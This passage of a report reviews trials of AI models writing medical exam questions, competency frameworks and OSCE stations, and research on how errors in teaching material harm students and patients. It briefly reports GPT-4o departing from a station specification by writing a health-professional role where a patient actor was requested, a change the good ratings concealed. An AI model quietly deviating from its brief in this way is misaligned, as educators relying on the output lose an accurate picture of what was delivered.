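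The paediatrician's questions separated stronger from weaker students better than Copilot's did, with a mean discrimination of 0.29 compared with 0.19. Fourteen of the 25 AI questions (56%) fell below 0.20, the usual minimum, and on three of them weaker students did better than stronger ones. Six of the 25 human questions (24%) fell below the minimum according to Knight and colleagues' table, though they write 26%, which isn't possible with 25 questions. Of the AI distractors, 47% were non-functioning, compared with 35% of the human ones.

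A trial at the University of Cologne had a different result. Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, matched 24 AI questions with 24 human ones on the same topics in radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology. Eight specialists wrote the human questions, and a second expert reviewed each one. GPT-4o wrote two drafts per topic, and the team used the second if the first was unsuitable. Both drafts were unsuitable for two topics, so the team prompted the model again.

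The team rejected drafts for factual errors or outdated information, ambiguity, a second possible answer, implausible distractors, obvious clues and the wrong level of difficulty. They changed almost nothing in the drafts they kept. Eighty-two students and 46 physicians then took the exam. The AI and human questions were almost equal in facility (0.67 and 0.65) and discrimination (0.29 and 0.27), and participants could not tell which questions came from AI.

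In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AI-generated questions in a regular university exam at Würzburg. They further trained a GPT model on lecture slides, past exam questions, national learning objectives and faculty publications. The model is GPT-4 in the abstract but GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is older and weaker, in the methods section. The exam had 15 AI-generated questions and 15 by senior faculty, and 157 students took it.

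Discrimination was poor for both sets of questions, at 0.08 for AI and 0.09 for faculty. The researchers excluded one faculty question because its discrimination was −0.22, but kept three AI questions with negative values. Including the excluded question would lower the faculty average to about 0.07. The trial shows that the adapted model could match a weak set of exam questions, which is not strong evidence that it could write good ones.

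The newest model in these trials did not have the best results. For *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), Damor, Gill and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a detailed prompt in July 2026 asking for 30 questions on endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment. They used every question it wrote. Two faculty members wrote another 30 under the same rules, and 100 dental interns in India answered all 60 in one supervised session.

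Claude wrote its questions in less than an hour, while the faculty members took several days. But Claude's questions were easier, and their discrimination was 0.16 lower on average. Discrimination was below 0.20 for eleven of its 30 questions, compared with two of the faculty's. On five of Claude's questions, each of the three distractors attracted fewer than 5% of the interns, although the prompt had asked for plausible options. On another 14, only one distractor attracted at least 5%, so the interns were mostly choosing between two answers.

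| Trial | AI questions used | Human authors | Facility: AI, human | Discrimination: AI, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHEAD | Redrafted until a student and two models approved | Second-year students | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.19, 0.25 |
| Paediatrics | 25 of 120, chosen for content | One paediatrician | 0.66, 0.59 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Cologne | First draft unless experts rejected it | Eight specialists, with peer review | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.27 (correlation) |
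| Würzburg | 15 from an adapted model | Senior faculty | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Endodontics | All 30 | Two faculty members | 0.84, 0.72 (medians) | AI lower by 0.16 |

The Cologne figures measure discrimination as the correlation between choosing the answer marked correct on one question and the total score. The rest of the column uses a different measure, so the Cologne figures can be compared only with each other.

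*AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, a Hong Kong study of a high-stakes exam, fits the general pattern. Its AI questions were easier than the human-written ones, with a mean facility of 0.78 against 0.69, and their discrimination was 0.22 against 0.26. With only 24 interns and residents taking part, the top and bottom 27% contain six or seven people each, so one person's answer can move a question's discrimination by about 0.15.

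### Ratings without candidates

Other studies asked experts to judge the questions but never gave them to students. In *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan*, Ito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2025) first had four models take the national exam for the technologists who operate scanners and radiotherapy machines. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 90% correct. The researchers then gave o3 five years of past questions and the official test specifications, and asked it to write 192 new questions in the same proportions as the real exam.

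One experienced teacher rated each question from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (ready to adopt). The average was 4.73 for coverage of the syllabus, 4.29 for difficulty and 4.18 for factual accuracy. Wording and usefulness for teaching scored lower, at 3.92 and 3.60. Reviewers complained of ambiguous phrases and of generic explanations that did not refer to the details in the question.

The researchers left out image questions, which all four models had answered less accurately. They also left out healthcare safety management, a subject added to the exam in 2025, because the model had no past questions to follow. Teachers most need fresh questions in new subjects, so the high coverage score applies to the easier part of the job.

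The nursing evidence has a similar gap, because *Can AI Write MCQs?* has no data on how students performed. It reports that experts considered ChatGPT's questions for graduate nursing students comparable in quality to educators' questions. The endodontics trial is a reason to be careful with such ratings, since its outside experts approved all 30 AI questions and the weak distractors became apparent only when the interns took the exam.

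### Why the results differ

Newer models don't explain the better results, because the trials so far don't show steady improvement with each generation. Copilot in March 2024 and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026 both did clearly worse than clinicians, while GPT-4o, released between them, matched clinicians in the Cologne trial. Current models may write better distractors than any of these.

Human selection probably matters more. The Cologne team rejected drafts with weak distractors, clues to the answer or the wrong difficulty, all of which affect the statistics. The paediatric examiner rejected a far larger share of questions, but mainly checked whether the content was accurate and relevant. The endodontics team did not select among its questions at all. If selection explains the difference, the Cologne result depended on a panel of specialists as well as GPT-4o, and a school that skipped the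 panel should not expect the same. However, the trials differed in many other ways, and none has tested selection by itself.

Many teachers rewrite the AI's drafts as well as choosing among them. Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, point out that much of the research covers raw output instead of the edited questions that schools use. Results for raw output may therefore understate the quality of questions at a school with careful editors. They are more relevant to an agent that writes a module exam with little supervision.

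The prompts also varied in detail. Knight and colleagues asked for questions on common topics, while the Cologne prompt gave each question a learning objective and a specific focus, and banned giveaway words such as "always" and "none". A detailed prompt isn't enough by itself to ensure good questions, since the endodontics prompt also had strict rules.

The significance of AI tying with or losing to human question writers depends on who those writers are. In AHEAD, AI lost slightly to second-year students, which is less impressive than matching eight specialists who reviewed one another's work. *Can students identify AI?* (Vogt, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard by placing 30 AI questions alongside 30 from the German national licensing exam. The licensing exam questions are a better comparison for anyone considering AI for licensure.

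Easy questions also do little to separate strong students from weak ones. In Würzburg, more than 90% of students answered most of the faculty questions correctly. If 98% of the 157 students answer a question correctly, only three get it wrong. The top and bottom groups have 42 students each, so even if all three mistakes come from the bottom group, the discrimination index is only 3/42, or 0.07. The same limit applies to AI questions that are too easy.

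Finally, these trials are too small to show that two sets of questions are equally good. The Cologne trial had 24 questions on each side, and they varied enough that the true difference in discrimination could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 in the specialists' favour to 0.08 in AI's favour. That range includes a gap nearly as large as the one in AHEAD.

### How often is the medicine wrong?

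The best-known error rate, now old, comes from a 2023 test of GPT-4 reported in *QUEST-AI* (Bedi, Fleming and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed GPT-4 sample questions for Step 2 of the USMLE and asked it to explain each answer and then write a similar question. Three physicians, who could look anything up, checked the 50 new questions, and at least one of them found a fault in 18 (36%). Of those 18, nine had more than one correct answer, six had a wrong answer marked as correct, and three had no correct answer.

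The system also had five other language models answer each question, and it flagged any question where at least one of them disagreed with GPT-4's answer key. It flagged 25 questions, including 15 of the 18 that the physicians had faulted. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to repair those 18, it produced a valid question in 11 cases, so a person would still have had to find the other seven.

The 36% of questions counted as faulty includes any that even one of the three physicians objected to. The physicians did not check the 50 official sample questions in the same way, so there is no human error rate to compare it with. Bedi and colleagues also found that people who did well on the official questions did well on GPT-4's, with a correlation of 0.95. But only five people took the test, and the correlation could be high even if several answer keys were wrong.

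Newer results vary widely. The internist corrected 25% of the cardiology questions, but some of those corrections may have changed only the wording, so the share with a medical error is probably lower. In the endodontics trial, the two outside experts found no factual errors or unsafe advice in Claude's 30 questions. They did not know which questions came from AI, which makes the result more credible.

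Thirty questions are still too few to rule out occasional errors. If 5% of Claude's keys were wrong in the long run, the chance that a batch of 30 would contain no wrong keys is:

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

If 5% of questions had wrong answer keys, about one batch in five would have none, and a 200-question exam would have about ten. Wrong keys have probably become rarer since 2023, but the studies can't show by how much because they used different subjects, methods and definitions of an error.

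Statistics from student trials cannot show whether a question's answer key is correct. Claude's endodontics questions had correct keys but weak discrimination, while the faulty anaphylaxis question could discriminate very well, because the students who had studied the module hardest would be the most likely to choose the antihistamine.

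## What goes wrong when AI writes competency frameworks and modules?

A mistake in a competency framework or module specification can affect every lecture and exam question that teachers or AI agents derive from it, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one question. The hardest mistake to notice is a missing skill, because reviewers judge what the document contains.

Researchers have tested AI on smaller parts of this work, mostly simulated cases and practical exam tasks. In the most relevant study, only one of five models covered all three categories of jaundice in newborns, though experts found few factual errors in the models' output. In none of these studies did AI write a whole framework or module specification, so the concern about those documents is partly inferred from results on smaller tasks.

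### How exam bodies learn what practitioners do

Most blueprints are based on a practice analysis, a survey of how often practitioners perform each activity and how much it matters. NCSBN surveys new nurses every three years, and its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes the latest round.

NCSBN interviewed nursing leaders about trends in health care, then recruited a panel of ten registered nurses who worked with new nurses or were new themselves. It asked each of them to collect work logs from at least four newly licensed colleagues. The panel wrote 149 activity statements from the logs, job descriptions, performance reviews and earlier lists.

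In April and May 2024, NCSBN sent the survey to 23,747 nurses who had recently passed the NCLEX. It split the activities among six versions of the survey, so each nurse rated only 24 or 25. Nurses reported how many times they performed each activity, from zero to "5 times or more", and rated its importance to patient safety from 1 to 5. Both ratings matter because a new nurse may go months without performing some critical tasks, such as treating anaphylaxis.

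Only 16.5% of the nurses surveyed gave usable answers, or about 650 for each activity. NCSBN followed up with some who had not replied and found their ratings were similar. More than 80% of respondents worked in hospitals, so the averages mostly describe hospital nursing. The survey could not measure an activity the panel had forgotten, although nurses could add comments at the end. The work logs reduce the risk of missing an activity because they record what nurses did, whether or not any textbook mentions it.

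The USMLE began its own practice analysis in late 2025. NBME explains that the exam's scope had changed only in small steps over the years and needed a more systematic review. Exam bodies typically conduct these studies every five to ten years. In January 2026, a panel of experts finished reviewing the current content outline and task list at a multi-day meeting (USMLE, 2026). Their suggestions shaped a survey of licensed physicians. NBME expected the first results in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and no changes to the blueprint that year.

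Exam bodies also change their exams between surveys. In June 2026 the USMLE strengthened its nutrition content in all three Steps, two years after an expert consensus statement proposed nutrition competencies for medical students and trainees. The change suggests that people can also give a topic too little weight when they write a blueprint.

### From survey to test plan

The NCLEX exam committee drafted the 2026 nursing test plan from the survey results, the panel's judgement and comments from nursing regulators. NCSBN's board and its Delegate Assembly, which represents the member boards, then considered the draft. *2026 NCLEX-RN and 2026 NCLEX-PN Test Plans*, by the committee's chair, Tillman, sets out the proposed changes. The plan for registered nurses keeps the same eight categories and percentages as in 2023, from 6–12% for Psychosocial Integrity to 15–21% for Management of Care, but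 renames one category and adds some activities.

The new plan took effect in April 2026 and runs through March 2029, according to NCLEX's *Test Plans*. A skill that the panel missed before the 2024 survey might therefore stay off the list for about five years. The process is slow, but hundreds of nurses have rated each activity on the list.

### What a language model does instead

A language model has no work logs or survey results unless someone supplies them. If a course leader asks for a competency framework, the model writes a plausible list based on its training text, and an agent may add what it finds online.

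The list could still be good. NCSBN publishes all 149 activities from its 2024 survey, so a model asked about American nursing may repeat many of them. But the model would have no source for a task that nurses have taken on since then unless someone had written about it. The risk is greater for a profession or country with no published survey to copy.

People also work from existing text. NCSBN's panel began with the old test plan's categories, and the USMLE's experts began with the current outline. A model could reasonably prepare a first list for either group, but practitioners would still have to supply the logs and ratings.

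A framework written from text alone can go wrong in at least four ways. The examples imagine a module on allergic emergencies.

| Fault | How it might look in the module |
|---|---|
| Missing competency | Nothing on teaching patients to use an adrenaline auto-injector |
| Wrong weight | Three lectures on rare immune disorders and ten minutes on anaphylaxis |
| Wrong country or old guideline | A referral rule that applies only in another health system |
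| Outcome nobody can assess | "Appreciate the seriousness of anaphylaxis" |

### The missing competency

Reviewers can miss a skill that an AI agent leaves out of a competency framework. For example, many patients who survive anaphylaxis go home with an auto-injector, a device for injecting themselves with adrenaline if it happens again. If the framework omits teaching patients to use one but is otherwise correct, a reviewer who checks each line against the national guideline will find nothing to change. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to ask what else the framework should include.

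The agent then writes the module from the framework. The specification has no session on auto-injectors, the lecture notes do not mention them, and the blueprint gives them no questions. If the module needs 20 outcomes and the framework lists 19, the agent's final check will still look perfect:

Coverage of the listed outcomes = 19 / 19 = 100%

Coverage of the needed outcomes = 19 / 20 = 95%

The agent can calculate the 100% itself, but it needs an outside list to calculate the 95%. A student or pharmacist can question a wrong dose, but people are less likely to notice that a lecture is missing.

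Broad categories do little to reveal a missing activity. The NCLEX plan divides 149 activities among eight categories, so the average activity accounts for less than 1% of the exam. If one were left out, questions on other activities in the same category could easily take its place.

In *Characterizing large language model generative artificial intelligence variability*, Joseph-Delaffon, Desgrouas and colleagues (2026) found gaps of this kind in material for an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students move between timed tasks called stations. At one station, a student might question an actor playing a patient while an examiner fills in a checklist.

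The researchers gave five models a prompt based on French national guidelines and a textbook chapter on neonatal jaundice, a yellowing of the skin in newborns. They asked for six complete stations. Experts generally rated the results highly and found few factual errors or missing details. But only ChatGPT 5.1 covered all three categories of jaundice.

ChatGPT 5.1's stations also needed the most revision, while experts most often judged Gemini 3.0 Pro's stations usable without changes. A teacher who chose the model that needed the least editing would have picked Gemini, which left out part of the topic. The models also set their cases in a narrow range of circumstances, and none consistently covered every area of communication skill.

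This was a small test on one chapter, and a teacher with only six stations to write might skip a category too. But the gap appeared even with a chapter for the models to work from, and rating the stations one at a time would not have revealed it.

### Twelve questions become four

Suppose a practice analysis supports giving medical emergencies 6% of a 200-question exam, but an AI-written blueprint gives them 2%:

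0.06 × 200 = 12 questions

0.02 × 200 = 4 questions

Consider a candidate who never studied emergencies, guesses 20% of those questions correctly and answers 70% of the others correctly. The candidate's expected score is:

With 12 emergency questions: (12 × 0.2) + (188 × 0.7) = 134

With 4 emergency questions: (4 × 0.2) + (196 × 0.7) = 138

If the pass mark is 136, this candidate would on average score two marks below it on the intended exam and two marks above it on the AI's version. Four questions also cover less of the topic than 12. If emergencies involve six important skills, 12 questions can test each skill twice, but four must leave out at least two.

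A reviewer can see that the blueprint gives emergencies 2% of the exam, but it is hard to tell that this is wrong, because few people could say from experience whether the figure should be 2% or 6%. The reviewer can compare it with practice data. In a module specification, the same mistake would also cut the time spent teaching emergencies.

### Sorting questions into topics

An exam with a correct blueprint can still give topics the wrong weights if questions are filed under the wrong topics. In *Evaluating Deep Learning and Transformer Models on SME and GenAI Items* (2025), NCSBN researchers Betts and Muntean tested whether software could sort questions into the NCLEX plan's eight categories.

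They took 6,839 questions that had passed pretesting and already had a category. They used most of these to train and tune several programs, and held back 20% for the final test. The best programs, from a family of language models called BERT, chose the right category for about 83% of the held-back questions.

Betts and Muntean then had both Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one question for each of the 149 nursing activities, for a total of 298. The sorting program put only about 61% of these in the expected category and roughly 116 in the wrong one.

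The program was trained on human-written questions, so it may simply have misread a different style. Or the AI questions may have drifted from their activities, so that a question about delegating a task to a colleague, for example, could become one about the patient's drugs. The study does not separate these explanations. Its prompt was very simple and did not include the categories, so a fuller prompt might give better results.

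Betts and Muntean suggest that automatic sorting could cut experts' work coding new questions by up to 80%. Their results support this more strongly for human-written questions than for AI-written ones. If the AI-written questions drifted from their assigned topics, an exam could appear to match its blueprint but test the topics in different proportions.

Schools do similar sorting when they build a curriculum map, which links questions and lectures to the topics they cover. *AI Curriculum Mapping Boosts Medical Exam Scores* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial in *npj Digital Medicine* that used such a map to guide students' revision. A language model linked practice questions to topics, and senior clinicians checked the result. Software then directed one group of students towards their weak topics, while a comparison group practised a shuffled but balanced mix.

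The guided students scored 70.2% on the final test, compared with 65.1% for the others, but 130 of the 500 students dropped out, which makes the comparison less certain. Clinicians had already checked the map used in the trial, so the trial does not show how accurate the AI's map would have been without their review. The software also could not direct students to topics missing from the map.

### Requirements from another country or an old guideline

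A new practitioner's duties depend partly on the country. Nursing regulators in Canada and the United States both use the NCLEX, yet NCSBN ran a separate practice analysis for each country.

A framework drafted from American text might expect new British nurses to supervise licensed practical nurses, a grade that does not exist in Britain. A British reviewer would probably notice that. A drug choice that is correct only in another country is easier to miss, because a reviewer who looks up the source will find a genuine guideline. Some of ChatGPT's answers to Peru's licensing exam were wrong in this way.

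Outdated guidance causes a similar problem. An exam committee can retire a single outdated question at the next review, but teachers and agents will keep writing new questions to match an outdated framework until someone revises it.

### Outcomes that nobody can assess

"Appreciate the seriousness of anaphylaxis" is a vague learning outcome because an examiner cannot observe appreciation. A testable outcome would be "use a training injector on the outer thigh of a manikin", which an examiner can watch a student do. If an agent has to test the vague outcome, it may write a question about symptoms and record the outcome as covered.

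Studies of OSCE stations have found a related problem in the examiners' checklists. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* (Zouakia, Logak and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4o to write stations, including one that simulated a team of agents. The simulated team followed its instructions well except when it wrote the checklist. GPT-4o had difficulty writing entries that were observable, distinct and detailed enough for examiners to mark consistently.

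*Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* (Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems. GPT-4o wrote five stations on topics such as severe pneumonia, and a teacher wrote five with the same learning objectives. Seven physicians with OSCE training rated all ten without knowing which were which. A majority considered all five of the teacher's stations good enough for students, but only one of GPT-4o's. The main complaints were inaccuracies and checklists that did not match the learning objectives.

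The one successful AI station did not follow its specification. The teacher asked for an actor to play a patient, but GPT-4o wrote a part for a health professional in all three attempts. Five of the seven raters still approved the station, compared with four for the teacher's version. The change may have helped, because raters found it unrealistic to explain detailed results on antibiotic resistance to a patient. But the station no longer tested whether students could talk to a patient about test results, and its good rating did not reflect this.

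GPT-4o also saved less time than it first appears. It cut the work by a median of 29 minutes per station, but a teacher had spent 24 hours developing the prompt, which grew to 3,000 words:

(24 × 60) / 29 = about 50 stations

A school would need to produce about 50 stations to recover that time, without counting the hours spent correcting them.

Szychowiak and colleagues used GPT-4o in August 2024. The newer models in the jaundice study made few factual errors, although the two studies used different topics and prompts. If individual stations keep improving, gaps across a whole set of stations may become the bigger concern.

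### Simulated cases and teams of agents

AI has done better on simulated emergencies, in which students treat a manikin. *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students* (Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues, 2026) compared five cases that students wrote with ChatGPT 3.5 to five that other students developed with faculty. The topics included alcohol withdrawal and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The ChatGPT cases took an average of 37 minutes each, while the faculty-guided cases took months of meetings and emails.

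Three outside physicians scored the cases without knowing how the students had made them. Overall scores did not differ significantly, though the ChatGPT cases scored higher for materials and resources. But the study had only five pairs of cases, and the physicians often disagreed, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The students using ChatGPT also started with the synopses and learning objectives of the faculty-guided cases. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT can help students develop cases from an existing plan, but it did not test whether ChatGPT could choose the right objectives.

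In *Beyond Chatbots*, Chow and Ng propose giving AI more of the planning. Their system uses seven agents to write scenarios for practising communication with patients. One agent coordinates the others. A second drafts a title and a table of objectives, and a third turns the objectives into three possible patient stories set in Singapore. Others write the student's instructions, the actor's script and the marking scheme, and the last assembles the finished scenario. Their institution is piloting parts of the system.

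An educator reviews each agent's work before the next agent starts, and so can correct an objective before the other agents build on it. Chow and Ng also argue that separate steps make it easier to trace a mistake to the agent that made it. A missing objective is harder to trace, because the educator at the first checkpoint is reading a list that the agent wrote.

Szychowiak and colleagues suggest a different order for OSCE stations, in which experts write the checklist first and the model then writes a case to fit it. The experts could still forget something, but they would decide what students need to show before seeing a polished draft that might leave something out.

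## How does an error in the material reach patients?

A mistake in teaching or exam material can affect patients in two ways. Students may learn something false and act on it when they treat patients. The mistake may also distort exam scores, so that a few unqualified people get a licence and some qualified people do not.

Experiments show that students learn false answers from tests and automated feedback, often without noticing. Most of this research comes from psychology laboratories and computing and statistics courses, and none of it tracks whether clinical errors learned this way carry over into practice. The effect on exam results is easier to calculate. Three wrong answer keys on a 200-question exam could wrongly fail up to 3% of candidates. False lessons are probably a bigger danger to patients than wrong exam results, because candidates just above and just below the pass mark know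 almost the same amount.

### Wrong options that students remember

Even a multiple-choice question with a correct answer key exposes students to false information in its wrong options. In Roediger and Marsh (2005), *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, students took a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test on which they had to supply the answers themselves. The first test greatly improved their memory of the facts it covered. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they gave one of those options as their answer. The researchers had warned them not to guess, so many of them probably believed the wrong answers they gave.

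The usual explanation for how students learn false facts from multiple-choice tests is that they pick a wrong option and then believe it was right. Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, in *Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions*, made the research more like real exams by using retired questions from an American college admissions test. High school students and undergraduates answered questions on biology, chemistry and history, and the practice improved their later answers overall in all three experiments. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, also concluded that the benefits of testing outweigh the harm from the false facts.

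Wrong options do more harm when students find the first test hard. In *When additional multiple-choice lures aid versus hinder later memory*, extra wrong options improved later memory if students had answered nearly everything correctly the first time, and harmed it if they had done less well. A question on anaphylaxis should therefore do little damage to students who know the treatment, and the students most likely to remember the antihistamine are those who were unsure to begin with.

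### Correct feedback helps, and a wrong key reverses it

Telling students the right answer reduces the problem. In the experiment reported in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, people read passages and took a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test, both feedback groups gave more correct answers and repeated fewer of the wrong options than the group without feedback. Marsh and Cantor (2014), in *Learning from the Test*, compared several remedies, including changing the number and plausibility of the wrong options, and judged that the best was to give students the correct answers afterwards.

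All of this assumes that the answer key is right. If it is wrong, the feedback spreads the mistake. After the faulty anaphylaxis exam, the feedback would reinforce the error in students who chose the antihistamine and teach it to students who had correctly chosen adrenaline.

A clear explanation of a wrong answer could make students more likely to repeat the error in related cases. *Beyond right or wrong* describes an experiment in which 64 participants from a Canadian and an Australian medical school took two practice tests a week apart. Those who received explanations did better on new, related questions than those who only learned whether they were right or wrong. The explanations in the experiment were correct. If a false explanation works the same way, a student who reads why the woman who ate peanuts needs an antihistamine may also give one to a man with a severe reaction to a wasp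 sting.

Accurate feedback has a similar side effect. Researchers at the University of Southampton found that people who saw the correct answer to a practice question were more likely to choose it later on a related question where it was wrong. For example, an antihistamine is a reasonable answer for a patient who only has hives. A module with ten questions on mild rashes and one on anaphylaxis might therefore lead some students to choose the antihistamine in both cases, even though every answer key is correct. The researchers also found that answering a practice question helps people recall accurate information about the options, which works against this effect.

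### When a computer marks a wrong answer as right

In the closest experiment to a wrong answer key, Li, Hsu and colleagues (*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, 2023) asked students in a programming course at the University of Illinois to explain short pieces of code in plain English. An AI system marked each explanation right or wrong and then showed sample answers. To create more marking errors, the researchers had the system mark every answer to two of the questions right and every answer to two others wrong. Students then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions.

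The researchers analysed 29 students who talked through their work with an interviewer and 36 who completed an online survey alone. The table gives the estimates for students whose first answer was wrong, adjusted for differences such as confidence and course grade.

| | Interview | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Realised the answer was wrong, when the system marked it wrong | 73% | 75% |
| Realised the answer was wrong, when the system marked it right | 37% | 20% |
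| Answered the later question correctly, when the system had marked the first answer wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Answered the later question correctly, when the system had marked the first answer right | 28.8% | 16.3% |

In the survey, which was more like ordinary homework, marking a wrong answer as correct more than halved the student's chance of answering correctly later. Students spent less time on the sample answers when they thought they had succeeded. But even those who spent as long as other students were less likely to admit a mistake. Some compared their wrong answer with the sample and decided that the two were similar.

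In the survey, success on the later questions fell by more than half among both strong students (from 45% to 19%) and weaker students (from 24% to 11%).

A wrong exam key could do more harm than the Illinois study found, because the students in that study had correct sample answers on the screen. A student reviewing the faulty anaphylaxis exam would see a wrong key and an explanation that supports it. But the Illinois students took the second test in the same session, so the results don't show how long the harm lasted.

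The opposite error, in which the system marked a right answer wrong, had weaker effects. Later success fell from 67.0% to 36.3% in the survey but did not clearly change in the interviews. Across both, 22 of the 23 later wrong answers still showed that the student understood the code. Most of the wrong answers came from rewording a good answer until it was too vague. By analogy, a student who chose adrenaline and lost the mark might keep the right belief, particularly if a teacher asked for the reasoning.

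### Few learners report a chatbot's mistakes

Students can also encounter errors in the teaching itself. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, with a small payment for using the button well. They had on average only a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

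Participants whose chatbot made errors answered 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems correctly, compared with 60% to 66% for participants whose chatbot made none. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. The drop was larger for people who knew less about statistics. Tiffany Li, who led the research, therefore suggests that teachers might save chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics.

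A 15% reporting rate is less alarming for a whole class. In a year group of 150, about 22 students would report the error, and a teacher needs only one good report to correct a module for everyone. But real students are rarely given a reporting button or paid, and a student who doubts an exam key may assume that the examiner is right.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes obvious mistakes, which mainly frustrate students, from convincing but wrong explanations. In six cases, for example, the AI treated two measures of correlation as interchangeable and left out an important difference between them. The researchers expect the second type to do more lasting harm, though they did not measure what students learned. Putting the antihistamine first is a mistake of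 the second type.

### Knowing the right answer is only partial protection

Laboratory evidence suggests that students may accept the module's version even if they already know about adrenaline. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, by Fazio, Barber and colleagues, participants answered general knowledge questions and two weeks later read stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, they repeated errors from the stories even when they had known the right answer. One of the researchers writes, in an article republished by Brewminate, that people were equally likely to pick up a false statement whether or not it contradicted what they knew.

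People also tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* reports this effect even among people who knew that the statement was false, apparently because familiar text is easy to read and they didn't stop to consult their own knowledge. Students on the faulty anaphylaxis module could read the same error many times, in the lecture notes, the practice questions and the final exam.

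These experiments used trivia, and people may read a story less critically than a medical lecture. The Brewminate article also notes that expertise seems to help readers notice errors. A final-year student who has treated anaphylaxis on a hospital placement is therefore better able to notice an error about it than a first-year student who has only read about it.

### Do the errors last?

Some false answers that people pick up from multiple-choice tests persist for at least a week. In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010) tested people immediately after they had studied and again a week later. The delay weakened both the benefits and the harm of multiple-choice testing, but people still gave some of the wrong options as answers. The harm was more noticeable if the multiple-choice test was also delayed.

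Correcting an error once may not be enough. In a 2011 experiment by Butler, Fazio and Marsh, discussed in Memory Key's *The problem in correcting false knowledge*, people readily corrected errors they had been confident about. Many of the corrections lasted a week, but some of the old errors returned. Memory Key suggests that people need to practise recalling the right answer several times, at intervals. If a school discovers its anaphylaxis mistake after the exam, a single email to the class might leave some students with the old belief.

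Practitioners have more chances to unlearn a mistake over years in a hospital than people do during a week in a laboratory. A pharmacist may query a prescription, a senior colleague may intervene, or the practitioner may see a guideline on the wall. These checks probably work best for tasks that come up every day. A new doctor who prescribes the wrong dose of a common antibiotic is likely to hear about it within days, but might not treat anaphylaxis for months, so a mistake about how to treat it could go uncorrected until then.

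Experience can seem to confirm the anaphylaxis mistake. A patient with a mild reaction may look better soon after taking an antihistamine. The doctor could conclude that the treatment order works, and then use it on a patient whose airway is closing. The registries and British figures described earlier show that people often give antihistamines before hospital and often fail to inject adrenaline. They do not show whether anyone learned the habit in training, but they suggest that everyday practice does not reliably remove it.

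A correct question on the licensing exam would not necessarily fix the belief either. A graduate who chose the antihistamine would lose one mark out of hundreds. Because exam bodies keep their questions secret, the graduate would not normally find out which answer was wrong. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on memory and testing, explains that a test without feedback strengthens memory of the answers people recall correctly but not of the ones they miss.

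### Three wrong keys and a pass mark of 120

Wrong keys can also change who passes. Suppose a 200-question exam has a pass mark of 120, and three of its questions have the wrong key. A candidate's deserved score is the one that correct keys would give. Someone who deserves 122 and answers all three questions correctly loses three marks:

122 − 3 = 119, a fail

The same happens to candidates who deserve 120 or 121, who get 117 or 118. If 1% of all candidates deserve each of these three scores, up to 3% of candidates wrongly fail.

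The real figure would be lower, because not everyone knows the right answer to all three questions. A wrong key also gives marks to people who choose the wrong answer it lists as correct. Someone who deserves 117 and chooses those wrong answers on all three questions gets 120 and passes.

Now suppose that, on each faulty question, 70% of candidates near the pass mark choose the right answer and lose a mark, 20% choose the wrongly credited option and gain one, and 10% choose something else. A person who deserves 122 fails only by losing all three marks:

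0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, or 34%

By the same method, someone who deserves a score of 121 has a 49% chance of failing, and someone who deserves 120 has about an 81% chance. If 1% of candidates deserve each score, about 1.6% of all candidates fail wrongly. About 0.1% pass wrongly, by a similar calculation for people who deserve 117, 118 or 119.

The balance changes if schools have taught the same errors that appear in the answer keys. Suppose only 30% of candidates near the pass mark now choose the right answer and 60% choose the wrong one that the key credits. The table applies both sets of assumed rates to 3,000 candidates.

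| | Wrongly fail | Wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Most candidates learned the correct treatment | 49 (1.6%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Most candidates learned the error | 9 (0.3%) | 36 (1.2%) |

An error in the answer key mainly harms candidates who deserved to pass, provided most candidates know the correct treatment. If most have learned the same error, more people pass who should have failed. This is an example of a shared error, meaning a mistake that the teaching, the key and the reviewers have in common.

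A candidate who should fail an exam can pass because of a wrong answer key, a skewed blueprint, or clues in the wording of the questions.

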